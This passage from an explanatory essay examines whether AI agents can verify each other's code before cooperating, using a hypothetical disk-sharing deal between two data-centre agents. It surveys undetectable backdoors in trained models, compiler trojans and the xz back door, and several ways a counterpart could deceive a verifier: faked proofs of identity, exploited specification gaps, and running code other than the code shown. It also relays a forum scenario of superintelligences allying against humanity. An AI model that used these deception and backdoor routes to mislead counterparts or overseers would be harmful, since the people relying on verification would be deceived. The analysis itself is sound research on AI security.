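None of this counts against a verifier that has given up completeness. Gumbau Mezquita even lists demanding proofs as one way of living with the problem. The AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts, and the verifier can check the proof quickly. The AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is the limitation already described, so the paper confirms the reply to the sceptics more than it refutes it. The paper also notes that its hardness results concern the worst case and don't make every safety property intractable.

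*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) derives the same three-way conflict and shows that any two of the properties are compatible. A verifier that approves every system is complete and fast, but in the disk-sharing game it would always cooperate. Exact solvers for neural networks are sound and complete, but their running time can grow exponentially. Tools that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's outputs are sound and fast, but they certify its behaviour only over a restricted range of inputs.

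One of Agarwal's two main theorems applies only to verifiers that judge a system by trying inputs on it. This restriction matters in the paper's own example, where a system has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 for any input above θ and 0 for any other, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. A tester that never tries an input in that gap can't tell them apart, while an agent that can read the code only has to look up θ.

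Gumbau Mezquita's paper has a similar limitation. It shows that a system can behave well on any finite set of inputs a verifier checks and misbehave on all others. Verifiers that rely on tests therefore fail, but a proof about a program's code can cover infinitely many inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, showing that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. A cautious verifier can treat the risk of a change after the check like any other claim it can't prove, and refuse to deal unless it has a proof that the part of the counterpart controlling the disks will stay the same until the deal is over.

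### Why neural networks are hard to check

Marcellino raised a more practical objection in a short forum post. People who imagine superintelligences proving things about each other's source code tend to forget that this code will probably be a neural network, which is poorly suited to formal methods. The proofs might exist but take far too much computation to find. One reader replied that superintelligences might no longer be neural networks after a long period of rapid improvement.

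Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. A proposed solution, here an input on which the network violates the property, can be checked quickly. But nobody knows a method of finding solutions that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result matters more here than Rice's theorem, which, as Agarwal points out, doesn't strictly apply to a deployed language model because the model handles a limited amount of text at a time and calculates with limited precision.

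The difficulty comes from the networks' units, called ReLUs, each of which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If a reader knew which units were active, meaning that they were passing on their inputs, the network would reduce to a simple linear formula. But a network with 300 units, far fewer than a large language model has, can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

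This kind of hardness arises when a promise has to hold for many inputs. If the deal depended on how the second data-centre agent responds to one known input, the first agent could check by running the network once on that input. But an agent that manages disks all night will receive requests and error messages that nobody can list in advance, and the first agent needs to know that the disks will stay open through all of them. That might still be provable for a particular network, since the 2017 result is about the worst case.

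### Code that someone has made hard to read

A counterpart may also have a reason to hide what its code does. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand by reading. If a perfect obfuscator existed, a verifier could learn nothing from the obfuscated code that it couldn't learn by running the program and observing its outputs.

*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) examines a conjecture that Barak and colleagues had earlier called a "scaled-down Rice's theorem". It concerns circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logical operations that turn a string of bits into a yes or a no. The conjecture is that if an efficient algorithm can decide whether a circuit has some property by reading the circuit, an efficient algorithm can also decide this by running the circuit on inputs of its choice,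 knowing only roughly how large the circuit is.

A tester may want to know whether any input makes a circuit output 1. If the circuit takes 100 bits and the tester can only run it, the tester may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰. Nobody has proved whether reading the circuit would make this much faster in general.

The sceptics would need this conjecture to extend Rice's theorem to real computers, and it was still open in 2017. Proving it would be hard, because a proof would also settle the best-known open problem in computer science by showing that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Impagliazzo and colleagues gave some evidence that disproving it would be hard too, by showing that if the conjecture fails in certain strong ways, there must be an unexpectedly fast way to tell whether any input makes a circuit output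 1.

Barak and colleagues proved that a perfect obfuscator for all programs is impossible, because the text of some programs always reveals something that running them does not. They also disproved a broader version of the conjecture, which covers questions where the reader only has to be right about circuits of certain promised kinds. That proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. These results count against the claim that reading code is never better than running it, but they do little to help a verifier, because the programs in the proofs are specially constructed and other programs may still hide the one fact the verifier needs.

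### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

The most worrying results for a verifier are about trained models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that responds to tiny changes in the input. On ordinary applications, the model works as well as one without a backdoor. But the company can sell customers advice on how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

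They proved three theorems about such backdoors. Each assumes that the tester is efficient, meaning its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the model.

| What the tester can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to run the model | Any | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The complete model and its training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
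| The complete model and its training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

Under the theorem in the table's top row, a tester without the secret key can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The other two theorems are stronger, because even a tester who examines every number in the model can do no better than guess whether it contains a backdoor. The dishonest trainer follows the standard training procedure on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. These theorems assume that no efficient algorithm can find certain faint patterns in data that looks random.

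These theorems imply that an efficient verifier can reject practically all backdoored models of either type only if it also rejects practically all the honestly trained ones. Even after reading the models in full, it can't tell honest ones from backdoored ones, so it must approve almost the same share of each. An honest counterpart of either type would therefore get almost no deals by showing its code to a verifier this strict.

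The two types of model are much simpler than a large language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues described the result as a proof of concept. They also discussed remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. The trainer could prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the customer supplied. The customer could also add random noise to each input to try to mask the small change that sets off the backdoor. But this works only if the customer knows roughly how large the change is, and a trainer who expects the noise can design the backdoor around it.

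### Reading a network as a brain scan

One critic on a forum said that AIs reading each other's source code sounded like humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The critic thought this would require much better interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Running a copy of the other AI in test situations wouldn't be an easy alternative, because an AI would have as much trouble as humans do keeping the copy safely contained. Someone replied that sufficiently intelligent AIs would see how much they could gain by coordinating and would overcome such obstacles. That may be right, but the reply doesn't explain how.

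Comparing a network's weights to a brain scan understates how much a reader has to work with. A brain scan is a blurred picture of a small part of what is going on, whereas the weights describe the network completely. A reader can also copy the network, change one part and run it again as often as it likes. But neither the scan nor the weights come with an explanation of what the parts do.

Interpretability researchers can often find a small part of a network that seems to account for a particular behaviour. But several different parts may seem to account for it equally well, and comparing their outputs doesn't settle which explanation is right, even on inputs quite unlike the training data. A verifier needs an explanation that also holds for inputs nobody has tried. Among the methods Agarwal surveyed in 2026, the fast ones with a soundness guarantee work over limited ranges of inputs. The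 usual methods of training language models to behave well have no such guarantee. The brain-scan objection therefore reasonably describes what a verifier could do with a large network today.

### How well language models predict cooperation from code

Ordinary program code is much easier to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict cooperation from such code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the public Axelrod library. A model read each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the programs to get the correct answers.

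They wanted to know whether the models were following the logic or relying on helpful names and comments. In a "masked" version of the code, they removed the comments and gave each program class a meaningless name. In an "obfuscated" version, they replaced all the other names too, including those of variables and functions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for six of the twelve models. All were prompted to reason step by step except o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length by default.

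| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Masking made little difference. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also described the effect of obfuscation as minor. That is true of the strongest models, but the two weakest in the table lost about 10 and 13 percentage points. Reasoning step by step helped a great deal, raising the accuracy of one small model, Mistral Small, from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models did worse on programs that made some of their choices at random.

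The results show that language models can follow the logic of short strategic programs without meaningful names, but they don't show that a model could act as a verifier. Renaming variables is a very mild obfuscation, since it leaves the program's structure untouched. People wrote these programs to play a game, not to fool a reader, and the models may have seen discussions of the same strategies in training. Newer models would probably score higher, but the more serious problem is that accuracy on a fixed set of programs doesn't establish soundness, because a counterpart that knows how a model reads code can look for a program the model misjudges. Against o4-mini, the counterpart could start with the roughly one in eight original programs that the model got wrong.

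In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, they could read the opponent's code and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to deceive where it helped. Only these agents regularly wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead, and they did not score substantially more than their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the opening match and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that respond to the other side's past moves. Agents that meet repeatedly can use those moves as evidence, which takes less work than analysing code, but the two data-centre agents will deal only once.

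The researchers didn't test formal verification, and they left open whether programs written by language models could come with machine-checkable proofs of safety.

### What a more intelligent verifier could and couldn't do

A superintelligent verifier could find proofs that a weaker one misses, and might see structure in a network that looks like noise to everyone else. AI agents can already do some of this for short programs, since they wrote most of the machine-checked proofs about DupocBot and related programs. Code that is opaque today may therefore be clear to a later reader. But the counterpart may also have become more intelligent, and its code correspondingly harder to follow.

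Greater intelligence wouldn't let a verifier solve an undecidable problem. Fox argues that an intelligent machine is a physical device, and that everything we know about physics suggests no such device can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't. A better device can only do some of the same computations faster, as a quantum computer can when factoring large numbers. If Fox is right, no verifier will ever have a check for cooperation that is both sound and complete over all programs.

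Whether a superintelligence could detect a well-hidden backdoor is less certain. If the assumptions behind the theorems are true and the model is large enough, no verifier with a feasible amount of computing power can detect the backdoor, however intelligent the verifier. But nobody has proved these assumptions. They would all fail if P = NP, and even if P ≠ NP, a superintelligence might discover a fast algorithm for a problem that the counterpart had assumed to be hard. So a counterpart that planted a backdoor couldn't be sure that a more intelligent verifier would miss it, and an honest counterpart couldn't count on such a verifier to confirm that it has no backdoor.

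## Whether a capable agent can be rewritten in checkable form

An honest counterpart whose code is too hard for the verifier to understand can write a proof itself and hand it over with the code. It needs a program for which a reasonably short proof exists. The 2012 sceptic doubted that a capable agent could turn itself into such a program without losing much of its ability.

### Finding a proof and checking one

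DupocBot's search is impractical because there are so many candidate proofs. In the disk-sharing example, the proof about the second agent's short program was 200,000 characters long, and with 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. But checking any one of them takes a single pass to confirm that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a system for formal mathematics. Its proof checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

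A program's author can find a proof more easily because they usually know why each loop stops and what each variable is for, and can change any step that is hard to prove correct. A stranger has neither advantage but can still check the finished proof. A verifier can therefore demand such a proof from a counterpart far more intelligent than itself, since a sound formal system has no valid proofs of false statements.

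### How proof-carrying code works

Software engineers have used this asymmetry since the 1990s. An operating system's kernel, its innermost part, can run a user's program faster without monitoring it, but this is safe only if the program has been shown to be safe beforehand. Necula and Lee (1996) solved this problem in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* with a method they called proof-carrying code, and Necula set out the theory in more detail in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

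1. The receiver publishes a policy that defines what the code may do. In one example, the kernel keeps a table with a tag and a data word for each user. A user's code may read its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero.
2. The author writes the code and labels each loop with a statement that stays true every time the loop repeats.
3. A published procedure turns the code and the policy into a single logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
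4. The receiver applies the same procedure to the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof really proves the resulting formula.
5. If it does, the receiver can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

The receiver has to trust only its own policy, the procedure that produces the formula, and the proof checker, so it doesn't need to know who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too.

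Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select messages from a network. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once. The filters then ran faster than those made by the other safe methods in the comparison. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula and Lee automated this for their filters, which had no loops, but no method can automate it for every program. An author who cannot find a proof can add safety checks to the program, which makes it easier to prove safe but slower to run.

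### A toy program for the disk deal

A verifier could use the same method for the disks. Suppose it publishes a short routine and promises to deal with any program that passes this check:

- The program contains the published routine, character for character.
- An attached proof shows that nothing else in the program can alter the routine, stop it from running, or change the disk-access rules before morning.

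The routine is simple. It applies this same check to the other program, opens the disks until morning if that program passes, and otherwise keeps them shut. The routine has to include a check for its own text, which Howard's quotation trick makes possible.

Suppose both data-centre agents pass the check. Each agent's routine verifies the other agent and opens its own disks. Nothing else in either program can interfere, so each agent gets 3. If the second agent fails the check, the first keeps its disks shut and gets at least 1. Each routine compares some text and checks a proof, and both steps are certain to finish. Neither routine has to predict what the other will decide, so Löb's theorem isn't needed.

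The rest of the program can be almost anything. The second agent can keep its neural network, because the network's billions of numbers are only data that a much shorter program multiplies and adds. A proof that this program writes only to its own area of memory doesn't depend on what the numbers mean. Necula proved this kind of property. If the network can also send commands to the operating system, the proof has to show that something blocks any command that would close the disks.

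Necula's receiver runs the checked code on its own machine, but in the disk deal the second agent runs on its own company's machine, so the first agent also needs to know that the code it checked is the code running there.

### Three things a proof could establish

The easiest claim to prove about a rewritten agent is that it will keep the deal. Keeping the deal is one property of one part of its behaviour, as in the toy program.

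It is harder to prove that the new program behaves like the old one. The old program is then the specification, and if it is opaque, the prover has to reason about all of it. The prover can avoid this by using a translation method that has been proved, once, to preserve the behaviour of every program. CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code, has such a proof. But translating a network this way would produce the same billions of numbers in another notation, just as opaque as before. A rewrite that helps the reader has to reorganise what the network does, and that reorganisation is hard to prove correct.

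Proving that the program has certain values is hardest, because someone must first define those values in formal language. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and leaving requirements like not driving humanity extinct for later.

The verifier needs only the first proof, that the disks will open. The rewritten agent's other abilities and its values don't affect this. The second claim matters a great deal to the counterpart, because a new version that keeps tonight's deal but can no longer run a data centre is no use to it. But it may not need a proof of that claim. It can run the old and new versions side by side on many tasks and accept a small risk of error. The verifier can't rely on such tests, because a counterpart working against it could have prepared for them.

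### What an agent might lose by rewriting itself

The 2012 sceptic illustrated the worry about lost abilities with a joke about an agent that turned itself into a regular expression, a notation for describing simple patterns in text. Such an agent would be very easy to analyse but could only match patterns. An agent that had adapted to one reader's methods could similarly lose the ability to adapt to the next reader's. The sceptic also objected that some algorithms may have no readable equivalent.

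A program can have a readable equivalent that nobody can identify. The program T described earlier opens its disks only if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If such a number exists, T does the same as a one-line program that opens the disks, apart from the delay. If no such number exists, T does the same as a one-line program that never opens them. One of these two programs is therefore equivalent to T, but nobody knows which. A counterpart may likewise have a simpler version of itself that it can't find.

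*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what programs lose when they are simplified for verification. It tested whether AI coding agents could write whole software repositories and prove them correct. In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. This supports a mild form of the sceptic's worry about lost abilities, since the simpler programs could do the same things but were slower.

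### Making only part of the agent readable

Someone replied to the sceptic that an agent doesn't have to rewrite all of itself. Any decision restricts what an agent will do next, and a deal with others need only restrict the actions it covers. The agent can adopt a transparent routine, such as the toy program, to control those actions, and once the deal is over, return to its ordinary way of deciding.

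The sceptic accepted this and compared it to signing a contract that a powerful government will enforce, but still feared that others might exploit a mistake in the routine. Those others might even have created hidden helpers to look for one. A proof removes this danger only for the properties it covers. The sceptic also imagined that the agent could end the routine if something unexpected happened. A verifier would have to examine any such exit closely, because a counterpart that decides for itself what counts as unexpected can end the routine at any time.

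A partial rewrite also makes it easier to satisfy several verifiers, because the counterpart can include a separate routine for each one without adapting the rest of itself to any of them. Two routines may still conflict. If each verifier demands that its own routine have sole access to the same disks, a program with both routines fails both checks. Giving each routine its own disks would solve this.

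In a later forum exchange, one participant proposed that an agent leave its own code alone and send a delegate, a simple, checkable program built to make and carry out a deal on its behalf. The delegates would read one another's code and negotiate, while the agents that sent them could remain inscrutable. Even humans could send delegates. Whoever sent a delegate would have good reason to make it easy to analyse, since the others would be reluctant to deal with it otherwise.

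### What holds the principal to the deal

A critic in that exchange imagined superintelligences dividing up the universe with nobody to enforce the result. The critic thought each would send a delegate that was built to win the largest concessions and knew nothing of its principal's real goals, and would then break the agreement. When the critic asked what would make the principals respect the outcome, the proposer replied that this was a separate question. The proposal assumed that some form of legitimate negotiation was taking place. The proposer added that intelligent agents could learn, as they learn anything else, whether the others would respect an outcome, and that the gains from cooperation would give them reason to share this information.

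This reply doesn't solve the verifier's problem if the delegate only signs agreements. The principal still controls the disks and its code is still opaque, so the verifier can't tell whether it will do what its delegate promised. A delegate helps when it controls whatever the deal is about. For example, if only the delegate can change the disk-access rules until morning, the principal's intentions don't matter until then.

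If the principal can't hand over the disks, it could hand over a deposit. With the payoffs used so far, betraying a cooperator brings 5 instead of 3. The principal therefore loses by betrayal if its delegate holds something that is worth more than 2 to the principal and is certain to give it up when the disks close. Betrayal is still possible, and the verifier has to know what the deposit is worth to the principal.

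Neither arrangement works well for a promise to refrain from something. Suppose the first agent also wants the second to promise not to attack its network tonight. The second agent can't hand over every means of attack to a delegate. A proof would have to cover everything the agent might do, so the objections about the burden of becoming readable apply in full.

For some promises of this kind, it may be enough to check each action separately. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that attach to every output a proof that it complies with a published rule. The system's reasoning can stay opaque. Avni, Dolev and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, for self-driving vehicles and for recommendations. A computer has to be able to apply the rule to each case, so "send nothing to this address" would qualify, but "do the other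 company no harm" would not. Something outside the agent also has to block any action without a valid proof.

### How much verified software costs

Until recently, verifying even a modest program took years. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, reported a 200,000-line proof covering 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The proof did not cover the assembly code or 1,200 lines of startup code.

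The effort does seem to improve reliability. The seL4 project quotes researchers who spent about six years of computer time looking for errors in CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrongly translated code.

Language models have since made proofs far easier to produce. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications in three languages and asked for code with a proof that it met them. Two of the languages, Dafny and Verus (a version of Rust), leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean requires the author to spell out more of it. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on about a thousand programming-competition problems in Rust. The hardest step was proving that a given program met a given specification. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving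 VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, attempted this step with their company's tool, which translates Rust into Lean. The table compares these results with those of Ye and colleagues.

| Work | Language | What the AI had to write | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Code and proof | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Rust (Verus) | Code and proof | 44% |
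| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Code and proof | 27% |
| *VeriContest* | Rust (Verus) | Proof | 13.82% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Rust translated into Lean | Proof | 100% |
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | Code and proof for whole repositories | 27 of 43 repositories |

The rows are not directly comparable because the problems and the number of attempts differed. The 13.82% in *VeriContest* is for a single attempt, whereas Serbanuta and colleagues gave their agents three hours and up to 40 official checks for each theorem. But newer models also seem to be much better at the task. When Serbanuta and colleagues used the benchmark's own method on its 50 problems with the longest known proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

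Their main run proved 1,325 theorems about 1,007 programs for $1,792 in total. The median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes. At these prices, a proof would rarely cost more than a deal is worth, at least for a short program that already has a clear specification. The results come from a company testing its own product, although Lean checked every proof.

The best agent in Ye and colleagues' test, which ran on GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. More recent models would probably do better. The agents failed most often when they had to prove a property of a whole program, such as that an output accounts for every relevant input. A counterpart that promises not to do something would also have to prove a property of its whole program.

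All of these projects started from a specification, and usually from readable code too. Someone rewriting a trained network has no readable code, and has no specification because nobody can formally describe everything a large network has learned to do.

### Rewriting half a million lines

A large rewrite in 2026 shows how much assurance a program's owner may accept. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), written by Bun's creator, describes how copies of an Anthropic model translated its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* put the cost at about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but there is some outside confirmation that the new version works. Willison (2026)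 examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it was already running on the Rust version.

The reason for the rewrite was similar to the reason for demanding that a counterpart rewrite itself. Bun kept having memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Zig's compiler relies on programmers to avoid these errors, but Rust's compiler rejects many of them in the safe part of the language. The translation therefore let a machine confirm a property of much of Bun that people previously had to check by hand. Some of the new code was still outside safe Rust, and Sumner planned to reduce it gradually.

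To check that the new Bun behaves like the old one, Sumner relied on an existing test suite with about a million individual checks, and on copies of the model acting as reviewers. Each reviewer saw only the proposed change and was told to find faults in it. One caught code that the compiler had accepted but that would have released the same piece of memory twice. Nobody proved that the two versions behave the same. These checks might satisfy a counterpart that wants to confirm it has kept its own abilities, but a verifier that suspects the counterpart of hiding something needs a proof.

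Bun was also much easier to rewrite than a network would be. People had written its Zig code with meaningful names and a clear division into files, and the translation deliberately kept that structure. A trained network has nothing comparable for a translator to follow.

### Writing down what the deal requires

A valid proof can still be worthless if it proves the wrong thing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. On a set of short tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what their result should be, so Dafny had confirmed only basic points, for instance that they would finish. In just 1.9% did the proof refer to the separate specification of the task. (The 1.9% figure is a little harsh, because it excludes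 programs that stated a meaningful requirement directly in their own code.)

Even when a proof has to refer to the specification, a wrong program can pass if the specification is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. Their own system requires proofs to refer to the specification, and between 11% and 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

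In the disk deal, the verifier writes the specification, so the counterpart can't choose an empty one, but the verifier may still leave a gap. Suppose it requires that the disks accept connections until morning. The counterpart could comply with disks that have no free space, or that erase everything at dawn. An ordinary programmer might leave such a gap by accident, but a counterpart with opposed goals will look for one. Avni and colleagues treat the correctness of the specification as a separate problem that their method doesn't address.

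A specification can also be so strict that no program can satisfy it. The verifier will then turn away every counterpart, including those that want to cooperate. While building their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let AI agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, which helped uncover errors that human reviewers had missed. A counterpart could likewise submit a proof that the verifier's specification is impossible to meet, and the verifier could check the proof and correct its policy.

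### Building capable systems as plain code

Some researchers hope to avoid rewriting networks by using them only to write other programs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because the inside of a network is too messy to verify. Networks would help to discover algorithms, which other AI tools would turn into ordinary code with proofs. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger fraction of their knowledge in this way. He argued that cats can't write code at all, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. If he is right, the most capable counterparts will find it easiest to rewrite themselves in checkable form. But he gave no measurements, and a more intelligent network may also acquire more knowledge that is hard to write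 down.

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose having language models build capable systems as readable code, one reviewed change at a time. They point to the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale of playing strength while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, before it began using a neural network in 2020. They acknowledge that nobody has mastered Go or large-scale image recognition without deep learning. They see the central question as whether general ability requires large, densely connected networks or could come from separate parts that people can understand.

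In a small test of their own, they built a readable flower recogniser from separate tiny networks for petals, leaves and so on. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a single small network and 50% for guessing, so it made three times as many errors as the single network. They could swap one petal recogniser for another without a noticeable loss, which suggests that the parts really were separate.

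Segerie and Gédéon aim only for code that people can read, which they expect to be far easier to achieve than code that is proven correct. Readable code would help a developer find mistakes, but a verifier dealing with an opposed counterpart would still want a proof, because a reader can miss a flaw that the code's author has carefully hidden.

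## Whether the code shown is the code that runs

A proof can show what a program will do if it runs, but not whether it is running. Suppose the second data-centre agent sends a short program with a valid proof that it will open the disks. The first agent checks the proof and opens its own disks. But the program is only a file. The neural network still controls the second company's disks and keeps them shut. The first agent gets 0 even though it checked the proof correctly, and DupocBot would be exploited in the same way.

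### Whether a clever agent could fake any proof

One forum participant argued that an agent has no reason to believe the source code another agent sends it, and that the problem gets worse as both become more advanced. If a superintelligence could prove that it always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could also fake the proof. The participant had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, but admitted that this was too strong. Two copies of the same program might be an exception, though even they could cheat.

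This argument conflates the proof that a program will cooperate with the evidence that the program is the one running, and it holds only for the second. Even a very intelligent defector can't produce a valid proof that it will cooperate. But the evidence that a particular program controls the disks consists of messages, chips and camera pictures, which an intelligent counterpart may well be able to fake.

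In the thread where others proposed legible delegates, which was about a debate between the hacker George Hotz and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic made the physical version of the argument. The critic, who thought Hotz would agree, imagined ten superintelligences that join forces against humanity and promise never to betray one another. Nine then turn on the one whose goals are most unlike theirs, and the betrayals continue. Swapping source code wouldn't stop this, the critic argued, because the superintelligences run on whatever hardware they have and no neutral party can confirm that the code is genuine.

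Suppose an agent claims to be a copy of GPT-5, and another GPT-5 tests it by asking for one of the weights in its network. An impostor needs only a copy of the weights to answer correctly. An agent whose program has been altered could also keep the original program in a sealed-off part of its memory and use it to answer.

The one exception the critic allowed was that superintelligences could identify each other in a similar way to phones, if someone had supplied them all with suitable hardware. A phone can prove its identity because a separate processor holds a secret key, which the rest of the phone's software can't read, and signs messages with it.

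Another participant proposed a test that needs no special chip. The verifier writes a program that unpacks itself and produces a secret in 10 seconds on a known type of processor. If the secret arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest possible simulation of that processor would take 20, the program probably ran on a real one. The verifier would need to know in detail how the processor works, and a counterpart with secretly modified chips could still cheat. The test also can't show that the processor that ran the program is the one controlling the disks.

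### Clean source code and a compromised machine

A counterpart may also run code that differs from the code it shows without meaning to deceive anyone. Programmers write source code as text, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the processor executes. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could insert malicious code into a binary that doesn't appear in the program's source.

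1. Someone alters the compiler so that it recognises the program that handles logins and adds a back door while translating it.
2. They alter it further so that it recognises its own source code and adds both alterations to any new compiler it produces.
3. They remove every trace of the alterations from the source code and keep only the altered binary.

Anyone can now read the source of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, and recompiling both doesn't remove the back door. Thompson built such a compiler and let some colleagues copy it. They never found the back door, though they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

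In the disk deal, a proof about source code may therefore not hold for the binary. David Wheeler showed in 2009 how to test for Thompson's trick. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary bit by bit. If they match, the binary does what its source says, unless the unrelated compiler contains a trigger for this compilation. The tools can also be built up from a program small enough for two rival agents to read in full. Nieuwenhuizen and Courtès reported in 2023 that the GNU Guix project builds more than 22,000 software components starting from a 357-byte program.

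The source used for the build also has to be the text that the verifier read. In 2024 a back door was found in xz, a widely used compression library. Part of it was only in the release archives, which one of the project's maintainers had made and signed. Rebuilding from those archives would have reproduced the back door. A careful verifier would therefore build the binary itself, from the text it has a proof about. But the counterpart could still accept that binary and run a different one.

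### Rebuilding an agent while the other watches

Tim Freeman suggested a way around this on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Suppose agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs source code S.

1. A agrees to let a new machine, A′, replace it.
2. A and B both watch the construction of A′ and confirm that it runs S.
3. A hands all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

In monitored construction, B watches A′ being built from start to finish, so it knows what went into A′ and doesn't need to find out what A was running.

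Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed on the same list that two AIs could build a third together and give it everything they own. Companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. Trading involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because one side lacks information. Merging avoids some of this, but the owners then have to monitor managers whose interests differ from theirs. Dai thought AIs could avoid that problem too, because they would only need to check the new AI's goals once, while building it. This seemed to him much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might end up merging into one.

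In 2009 Dai combined the two ideas. Agents A and B bargain until they agree on a program, build a machine to run it while both watch, transfer their resources to the machine and shut down. The only difference from Freeman's procedure is that B also hands over its resources and shuts down. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction" and argued that it was as plausible as agents knowing each other's source code, because both need the same physical process.

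Dai wanted to do without courts, and he treated bargaining as a separate problem. He also conceded that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist. A critic had pointed out that rebuilding would take a lot of resources, might be impossible for agents separated by astronomical distances, and might meet objections from minds other than machines.

### Two games with the same equilibria

Participants in the 2009 discussion compared the two approaches by defining a game for each, both based on an ordinary two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

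- The swapping game is the program game described earlier, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's.
- In the merging game, each player submits a plan, which names a move for both players, and a fallback move for itself. If the two plans are identical, both players make the moves in the plan. Otherwise each makes its own fallback move.

A player's security value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. The discussion concluded that, under conditions explained below, an outcome can be an equilibrium of either game exactly when it gives each player at least its security value.

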